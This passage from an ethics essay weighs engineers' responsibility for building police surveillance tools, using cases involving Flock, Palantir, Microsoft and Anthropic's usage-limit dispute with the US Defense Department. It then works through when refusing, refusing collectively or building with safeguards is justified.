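Even a perfect prediction of how people judge wouldn't establish how they ought to judge. If replaceability really did reduce blame, a company could make its engineers less blameworthy by hiring more of them. The only engineer at a firm who could write a harmful feature would be guilty of writing it, but would be nearly blameless for the same work, done for the same reasons, if nine colleagues could also write it. This is good reason to suspect that the participants' habit of blaming replaceable people less misleads them about harmful work. The habit may still be sensible for giving credit, since a village has reason to value its only tailor.

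### Passing responsibility along

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied *moral disengagement*, his term for how people do harm without feeling guilty. His *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) describes several ways of doing this, such as using sanitised language or blaming the victims. People can also minimise their own part in the harm, either by attributing responsibility to someone else, typically someone with authority over them (*displacement of responsibility*), or by spreading it so thinly over a group that nobody feels much of it (*diffusion of responsibility*).

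In a software company, responsibility can easily become diffused without anyone planning it. A salesperson reports that police departments want names shown beside license plates. The manager puts the feature on a list, the engineer writes the matching code, a lawyer confirms that no law forbids it, and someone else trains the customers. Each of them can truthfully say that other people did most of the work and made most of the decisions. Displacement occurs when the engineer says her manager made the decision and the manager says customers asked for the feature.

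Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, gave children aged 10 to 15 a questionnaire with 32 statements, four for each of eight mechanisms. One statement about displacement was that children who live in bad conditions can't be blamed for behaving aggressively. Children who agreed with more of the statements tended to behave worse, but agreement wasn't linked to their families' socioeconomic status. The study doesn't show whether the excuses led to the bad behaviour or followed it. Children who agreed with statements about one mechanism also tended to agree with those about the others, so the effect of displacement or diffusion alone is unclear. Findings about children also may not apply to software developers.

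Surveillance companies have gone further and passed responsibility to voters. *How Surveillance Firms Use 'Democracy' As a Cover for Serving ICE* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2025) collects examples. Langley wrote in June 2025 that Flock relies on the democratic process to settle what is acceptable in cities and states. He told Forbes that "no one elected me the police chief of America". Daniel Heinen, founder of GeoSpy, whose AI identifies where a photograph was taken, said, "It's not my job to play the ethics game", because elected officials would work it out. Internal Palantir material justified the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) partly by citing a bipartisan public desire for enforcement.

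Some insiders at the companies saw the defence as a way of avoiding responsibility. One Flock source called it a "good way to pass the buck" and avoid building in safeguards. Another Flock employee wondered whether the company would go along with whatever customers wanted as the law changed. A former Palantir employee thought that telling people to vote was not a reasonable answer to someone whose software had helped send US citizens to a foreign prison without due process. Cox granted his sources anonymity, and employees who talk to a reporter about this are likely to be the unhappy ones, so their views aren't good evidence of what most staff think.

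The defence is right that elected officials should decide how the police work. A vendor that overruled a city council because it disliked the council's politics would be taking a power nobody gave it. But a council that permits plate readers doesn't order anyone to build them, so an engineer who refuses to write the feature isn't overruling voters, any more than a printer who turns down a campaign leaflet is interfering with an election.

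Voters also can't authorise a practice they never considered. Gregory Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Cox that people who voted for Donald Trump were hardly voting to open their tax records to other agencies. He added that the US constitution limits what governments may do to individuals, including non-citizens, who can't vote the practice out. Likewise, voters haven't authorised the engineer's feature if it reaches a police department as a software update that no council votes on.

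According to *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan's STPP, Illinois secretary of state Alexi Giannoulias discovered that Flock had been illegally giving US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in the state, and ordered it to stop. Flock says it relies on the democratic process to set limits, but it had allowed searches beyond a limit that Illinois set through that process.

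Langley had also said that Flock has no real control over what a local government chooses to do. But Cox notes that after 404 Media's reporting, Flock removed certain states from its national search tool to comply with their laws and paused a pilot that gave the border agency direct access, so it does have considerable control. The defence fits Palantir even less well. The company discusses the ethics of particular customers internally, and some of its staff argue that working with ICE will make the agency more accountable. Having decided that the work is good, Palantir can't also claim that somebody else made the decision.

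The "democracy" defence, which holds voters responsible for deciding which tools are acceptable, also conflicts with the out-of-the-bag argument. Voters can be responsible for a tool's spread only if they can reject the tool, and if they can reject it, its spread isn't inevitable.

### Whether blaming workers lets companies off

Critics of surveillance can have the opposite worry, that arguing about one engineer's conscience makes it easier for her company to treat the problem as hers. After a scandal, the company could dismiss her, apologise and keep selling the feature. Legislators could praise engineers who refuse to build such tools and never pass a law.

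How responsible the engineer is depends on what she did, what she knew and how her work led to the harm. The worry would be justified if blame were a fixed amount, so that more for her left less for everyone else. But if an inquiry found that the police chief had ignored three warnings about the officer who stalked his former wife, the chief would be more to blame than people had thought, and the engineer would be no less to blame than before. Fischer and Ravizza make a similar point about Charlie and Betty, who may each be fully responsible for the president's death, though neither is solely responsible.

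So neither she nor her company can reduce their share of the blame by pointing at the other. The company's share is usually greater, because it chose the product, the customers and the defaults, and it keeps the profits.

Newspaper space and legislative committee time are limited, though, so a campaign that uses them to name junior engineers has less left for criticising executives and lawmakers, even if everything it publishes about the engineers is true. Campaigners therefore have reason to choose carefully whom they criticise first and most loudly.

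The amount owed for damage is also fixed, and Swenson explains who should pay it. Two people each recklessly fire a rocket into the air. One rocket burns down a house and the other lands harmlessly. Swenson thinks they deserve equal blame, but if only one of them can be made to pay for the house, it should be the one whose rocket hit it. He also thinks Alissa owes the full price of the window, even though Emily would have broken it if Alissa hadn't. By the same reasoning, if the officer's former wife sues the company that built the feature, the company can't tell her to seek payment from the competitor that would have built it instead.

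### What does reduce blame

Ignorance is the most familiar excuse, but it has to be reasonable. Few people would blame Kurt if he had reasonably mistaken John's lunch for his own when he took it. An engineer who worked on plate readers in 2015 might honestly not have expected officers to stalk people with them. After the arrest of Christopher Goodson in Florida and dozens of similar cases, an engineer starting in December 2026 can't easily claim that. An engineer who suspected it and decided not to ask can't easily claim ignorance either.

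Pressure reduces blame by degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that threats range from mild to overwhelming, with no obvious place to draw the line. An engineer who would lose her right to stay in the country along with her job is under far more pressure than one with three other offers. But Frankfurt's test applies here too, so the pressure reduces her blame only if it is why she built the tool. If she liked the project and would have built it even with three other offers, the risk to her visa doesn't excuse her.

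A minor role also reduces a person's blame, whether or not they are replaceable. The only tester in the company may be irreplaceable, but she bears little blame if she merely checks that the name appears in the right place on the screen. The person who designed the whole system bears much more, even if ten others could have designed it. It matters most whether someone made decisions or carried them out. Wu and Gerstenberg cite research in which people held the decision-maker more responsible than the person who did the work, and suggest that this may be because the person who did the work is easier to replace. A simpler explanation is that the decision-maker had more say. The more choices the engineer's manager leaves to her, the larger her role.

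Real attempts to limit the harm can also reduce blame. A case-number field that accepts any string of letters will stop nobody, but one that checks the number against the department's records, with a log that someone outside the department reads, would stop some searches and expose others. It also counts in her favor if she objected in writing before the release, when that could still have changed something, and if she lost anything by pressing her objections.

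If Swenson is right that luck doesn't change how much blame people deserve, it matters less whether the attempt succeeds. Suppose the engineer designs the check properly, and her manager removes it the night before the release without telling her. The drivers are no safer than they would be without her work, but she deserves the same credit as if the check had stayed. If she then finds out and builds the next version the same way, she can no longer say she didn't know.

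## Choosing between refusing, refusing together and building with conditions

The engineer can answer her manager by refusing to link plate records to face search, asking her colleagues to refuse with her, or building the feature on conditions that make it harder to abuse.

Refusing alone is simplest because she needs nobody's agreement. It does the most good where few people could do the work, or where her manager gives up easily. If a colleague takes over the same week, she bears the consequences of refusing without having helped the drivers. Refusing together takes more effort, and several people may lose their jobs, but it can make the manager's prediction about her colleagues false. Building with conditions is most attractive when someone careless would certainly do the work in her place. It also lets her keep her salary, so she should check the case for it more strictly than the case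 for the other two.

### "Better us than them"

The usual argument for building with conditions is that somebody will build the tool, so it had better be somebody with scruples. People often also say that refusing makes no difference, but the two claims can't both be true for the same tool and the same people. The earlier formula for the harm that refusing avoids gives zero if refusing makes no difference, and a negative number if refusing lets in a worse builder.

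The two claims also need different evidence. The engineer who says she makes no difference would have to show that her substitute would build the same tool. If she says she is the better builder, she would have to show that the substitute's version would be worse, which means that her own design decisions matter and she has to answer for them.

A careful builder might combine them: "At best my safeguards help, and at worst I've built what somebody else would have built." That is consistent, but it leaves out the possibility that building makes things worse. In the earlier example, refusing had a one in ten chance of stopping the feature and otherwise delayed it by two months. If the engineer builds it and her manager then removes her safeguards, she has given up both the chance of stopping it and the delay, and gained nothing.

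### Four tests

All four tests bear on whether refusing really would leave people worse off.

*The worse builder is real.* She should be able to name who would do the work and what they would leave out. "Somebody less careful" is too vague, since most people think they are more careful than their competitors. The substitute's version must also be harmful enough to make building the better choice, which on the earlier figures meant about 15 per cent more harmful.

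Building with conditions depends on safeguards that bind the customer. A usage policy works only if the police department follows it when nobody is watching, and a setting works only until an administrator changes it. A check on the vendor's servers that compares each case number with the department's records is much harder to avoid, but it doesn't stop searches that have a genuine case number and are wrong for another reason.

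If she plans to leave should the safeguards fail, she needs to decide in advance what would count as failure and how she would find out. After three years she will have a higher salary and customers who depend on her, and each new breach will look small beside the ones she has already accepted. A customer that knows its vendor will never leave can also ignore the vendor's conditions.

*Her entry does not speed up rivals.* Suppose, with invented figures, that her company can sell a version that does 7.5 units of harm a month for 60 months, or 450 in all. If the company stays out, a rival will serve the same departments a year later with a version that does 10 units a month, or 480 over the remaining 48 months. Entering then does 30 fewer units of harm. But if the launch prompts the rival to start selling to a second group of departments six months earlier, also at 10 units a month, that adds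 60 units, and entering does 30 more units of harm than staying out.

### Palantir's civil-liberties team

Palantir uses the "better us than them" argument more openly than most companies, and it has a team that is supposed to make the claim true. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026) describes this Privacy and Civil Liberties team as engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who build privacy protection into the company's products. The team also helped set up channels, including an ethics hotline, where employees can report work they think crosses a line.

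The hardest case for the team is Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE. Some staff think this work makes the agency more accountable. That may be true, but to pass the test of the worse builder, they would have to name the supplier ICE would otherwise use and the protections that supplier's software would lack.

Palantir defends itself by insisting that its clients control their data, which makes it hard to hold the customer to conditions. The team can build access controls and search logs into the software, but if Palantir's claim is true, the team can't make ICE use these safeguards. The hotline puts pressure on Palantir's managers but not on the agency.

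As for leaving, Palantir says it regularly turns down work. But it has worked with ICE since the Obama administration and has continued through the Trump administration's crackdown in cities such as Minneapolis, despite criticism from its own employees. Palantir could make its claim more credible by publishing the conditions under which it would stop working with ICE. It is harder to judge whether Palantir's presence has drawn rivals into the market.

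The team may have made Palantir's software better than it would have been without them. That supports "better us than them" only if the software was better than what ICE would otherwise have bought.

### Foreign adversaries

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Mathews that he would favour very heavy legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build it. Since he is sure they will, he thinks the US Defense Department should have wide freedom to use it.

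These rivals are real, and most of Karp's listeners would agree that they are worse, but they would not take Palantir's place the way a colleague would take the engineer's. If Palantir declined to build a targeting system for the Pentagon, China would not build it instead. China would have its own system either way, and the United States would have a weaker one. Karp's argument is therefore about falling behind, and it supports building only to the extent that an American system protects people from a foreign one.

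The argument about China does little to justify surveillance at home. A Chinese system that watches Chinese citizens does not identify drivers in Tennessee, and letting Tennessee police identify those drivers does not make them any safer from it. Karp seems to accept this. He said that he is "very sympathetic" to arguments against using these products inside the United States, and that technology companies should form a consortium to agree on what they will not do there. A vendor that cites China to defend plate readers goes further than Karp does.

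Even for weapons, the argument does poorly on the test about speeding up rivals, because officials in Beijing can cite American systems as their own reason to hurry. If each side would accept limits as long as the other did, both have a reason to negotiate. The negotiations might well fail because software is hard to inspect, but Karp's conditional is a better argument for trying them than for removing the limits.

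### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, built for the US military with conditions and then had to choose between keeping those conditions and keeping the customer. Its dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best-documented test so far of the "better us than them" argument.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic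 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

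Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

#### Each side's case

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit on surveillance because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military and that the department could choose another contractor, and he offered to help with the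 handover.

The department argued that a vendor should not restrict what the law allows. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict the department beyond the law and have an approval role in operations. He later said that officials would have had to call the company for permission to make an exception under Anthropic's proposal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that company control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in critical operations.

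The government is right that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Its argument about the danger is weaker. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in a parallel case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded before Lin that this is equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

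Karp told Mathews that the department had no plans to use these products on Americans. If he is right, the surveillance limit would have had little practical effect on the department, and the dispute was about whether a supplier may set limits at all.

#### Who took the work

The department already had substitutes for Anthropic. It had chosen Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI alongside Anthropic the previous July, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Trump's order.

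Replacing Claude took longer. In June the department was still testing models from the other three companies for its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 31 August it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in mid-September the department expected to move its last classified work off Claude by October, about seven months after the break. The military could use Claude for most of that time, so the seven months reflect the difficulty of switching rather than time spent without AI.

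It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's terms are worse than Anthropic's. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic would not accept without exceptions. But OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards, and says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that on 2 March the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

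Critics doubt that these limits hold. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims misleading at best. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained records through a lawsuit. They show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

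#### The tests

Anthropic clearly passes the test of being willing to leave. It gave up the customer when the department demanded new terms, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It does less well on binding the customer. Lin described the two limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the department used Claude. Anthropic would have had trouble noticing if the department had secretly broken the limits. OpenAI's cloud arrangement would do better on this test if it works as the company describes.

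Other builders were ready, though it isn't clear that all of them were worse. The test about rivals is the hardest to apply. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it may have led the military to rely on such tools before anyone else could. But the Defense Department signed four companies at about the same time in July 2025, so it would probably have come to rely on these tools without Anthropic, perhaps a little later.

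The surveillance limit also protected only Americans. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the limit did not protect a person abroad whose messages an agency had intercepted.

There is no public evidence that the department has used any company's model for mass domestic surveillance, so nobody can measure how much harm to Americans, if any, Anthropic's refusal prevented. But the refusal may have improved the terms that its replacement, OpenAI, signed. OpenAI's added wording covers purchased personal data, which Amodei had publicly complained about four days earlier, though OpenAI might have asked for that wording anyway.

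#### Where it stands

Two courts ruled differently because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

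On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

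Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If it stands, a supplier that sets conditions could lose more than the contract, which will discourage some companies from setting any, although OpenAI, which gained from the dispute, told the government that Anthropic should not get the supply-risk label.

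### Why refusing together changes the sum

Hegseth could say that he had other vendors because those vendors were willing. The engineer's manager can likewise turn to other engineers if they are willing. If each of ten colleagues says, "If I refuse, one of the other nine will build it", all ten may be right. But if all ten acted on their doubts and refused, they would all be wrong.

If the manager keeps asking until one of the ten agrees, the chance of a substitute is about 0.999, as before, and the engineer's refusal avoids only about 50 of the 600 units of harm. Now suppose that all ten refuse and the manager can't hire anyone else. Only a competitor can supply the feature. Say there is a 40 per cent chance that one does, a year later, with a version that does 5 per cent less harm over the remaining 48 months. Refusing now avoids

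0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × (120 + 24) = 417.6 units,

or about 70 per cent of the total, more than eight times as much.

Glover's objection to asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't apply here, because the engineer doesn't have to imagine that her colleagues will refuse. She can ask them, and asking may change what they do.

If nine of the ten people who could write a feature refuse, the tenth can still write it, so nine refusals may achieve little more than one. Someone organizing a refusal therefore needs everyone who could do the work more than she needs a majority of the company. She can ask each of them to promise to refuse if all the others do too, so that nobody takes a risk until the refusal has a chance of succeeding. The refusal still fails if the manager can bring in contractors who will do the work.

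Companies could do the same, and Karp's consortium would be one way, but competitors that agree not to sell something may break competition law. Employees and customers can sometimes act together across companies more easily. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, although their own employers stood to gain from its exclusion. City councils that cancel their Flock contracts are refusing as customers.

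### Hungary, Palantir and Microsoft

Under communism, many Hungarians who informed for the secret police reasoned that somebody else would do it if they didn't. Many also said later that they had reported only the most innocent things about the people they watched, which is like building with conditions. This limit did not bind the customer, because the officer who received the reports decided how to combine and use them.

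In the 1980s, as one Hungarian remembers it, more and more people dared to say no, and less and less happened to them. Each refusal may have made the next one safer, because the police could not punish everybody, or people may have refused because the regime was already softening and it had become safe. Probably both happened, and each reinforced the other. Either way, an informer who still believed in 1985 that refusing was ruinous and pointless was relying on old information.

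Former employees can criticize a company with less risk than current staff, but they have no work to withhold. In May 2025, 13 former Palantir employees published an open letter condemning its work for the Trump administration and accusing its leaders of betraying its founding principles. Palantir kept its contracts with ICE. The letter could only affect the company indirectly, by influencing current staff and people thinking of applying.

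Some Microsoft workers risked their jobs by protesting together against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud service, Azure. Hossam Nasr, who worked on Azure, helped to start the group No Azure for Apartheid after learning that the military used it. He says that the company fired him by phone in October 2024, the day after he organised a vigil on its campus for people killed in Gaza (In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Workers occupied the office of Microsoft's president, and the company dismissed several more people.

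In September 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its storage and AI services. The result was real but limited. Microsoft kept other Israeli military business, and the Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its recordings and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, not the protests, but that reporting relied partly on leaked company documents and people inside Microsoft. So employees probably did affect the outcome, though perhaps more by giving information to reporters than by occupying an office.

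Google's employees got their company to leave Project Maven, but Palantir took it on. Neither they nor Microsoft's protesters could reach the workers at the next supplier. Groups such as No Tech for Apartheid, which organises inside both Google and Amazon, are trying to solve this problem. In These Times notes that the protesters are still a small fraction of the workforce, and that many people who lost their jobs for dissenting have gone on organising for years.

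### What stops engineers from acting

Engineers are often unable to act on ethical concerns that they can describe clearly. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who had worked on software and interviewed 21 of them, asking whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system and what they did about them. The respondents had been writing code for an average of 17 years. Eleven described concerns about surveillance of workers or citizens.

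The engineers' concerns ranged from bugs to whole industries. Managers welcomed some of the smaller ones. One engineer's report of a mistake in safety software for construction cranes prompted a major investigation. Objecting to a feature was harder, because somebody had asked for it. One man's boss wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most had installed it on their personal phones. Objecting to the business itself was hardest. An engineer at a payday lender thought it pointless to raise his concern with the founders, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

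Widder and colleagues found that insecurity about money or immigration status, workplace culture and organisational incentives limited what people could do. Some respondents proposed technical fixes, others bargained within the company's incentives, and some resigned in protest. Several of these choices took a psychological toll. The researchers conclude that training people to spot ethical problems is not enough, and that people also need more power, especially collective power, to fix them.

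The respondents had volunteered, mostly after seeing posts on social media and programming sites, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. They were also describing their own past behaviour, which people tend to remember favourably. The researchers didn't compare engineers who acted together with engineers who acted alone, so the case for collective power is an inference from the barriers people described. The inference is plausible, because a manager can dismiss one worker on a visa much more easily than a whole team.

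The engineer's manager is likely to listen if she says that the feature accepts invalid case numbers, less likely if she says that it should not exist, and least likely if she objects to selling software to the police. She shouldn't let her manager's likely reaction determine what she thinks is wrong, but it can help her decide what to raise first and when she will need other people's support.

### The engineer decides

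Under the first set of facts, only the engineer and two colleagues understand the plate records well enough to build the feature, and one of those colleagues is already uneasy about it. No competitor offers the link. The manager wants it for a trade show and has dropped features before when somebody objected. He won't accept a case-number check because customers find it annoying. The engineer has savings and another job offer.

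She should refuse, but talk to the other two first. She can't build with conditions, because the manager has rejected the only condition that mattered. Given his record, she puts the chance of a substitute at 0.4. With the earlier figures for delay and quality, refusing alone avoids 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 49 = 379.6 units, or about 63 per cent of the harm. If the uneasy colleague joins her, the chance of a substitute falls further. She should also give her reasons in writing, so that the company's lawyers and whoever takes over the work have to read them.

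Under the second set of facts, a rival has finished its own version and will start selling it to the same departments in January, with no check. The departments would rather stay with the engineer's company and will accept a check. The feature runs on her company's servers. Her manager agrees in writing that the feature will compare each case number with the department's records, send the search log to an auditor outside the police, and stay off in any city until the council has voted for it. The rival's launch date is fixed, so her company's product won't bring it forward. She has told her manager that she will resign if he removes any of these conditions.

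Here she may build it. If the rival's version does 10 units of harm a month and hers does 6, refusing adds 240 units over 60 months. Even if she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that her manager will break his word and make her version as bad as the rival's, refusing adds 160 on average. Under act consequentialism she should go ahead, and she meets Gardner's condition as long as she takes the work to keep the worse version out. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to name every passing driver could still refuse, since the check only limits who searches for those drivers.

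She also has to find out whether the conditions hold. Before she writes any code, she arranges to see the auditor's report three months after launch, and she tells a friend outside the company how many unexplained searches would make her leave.
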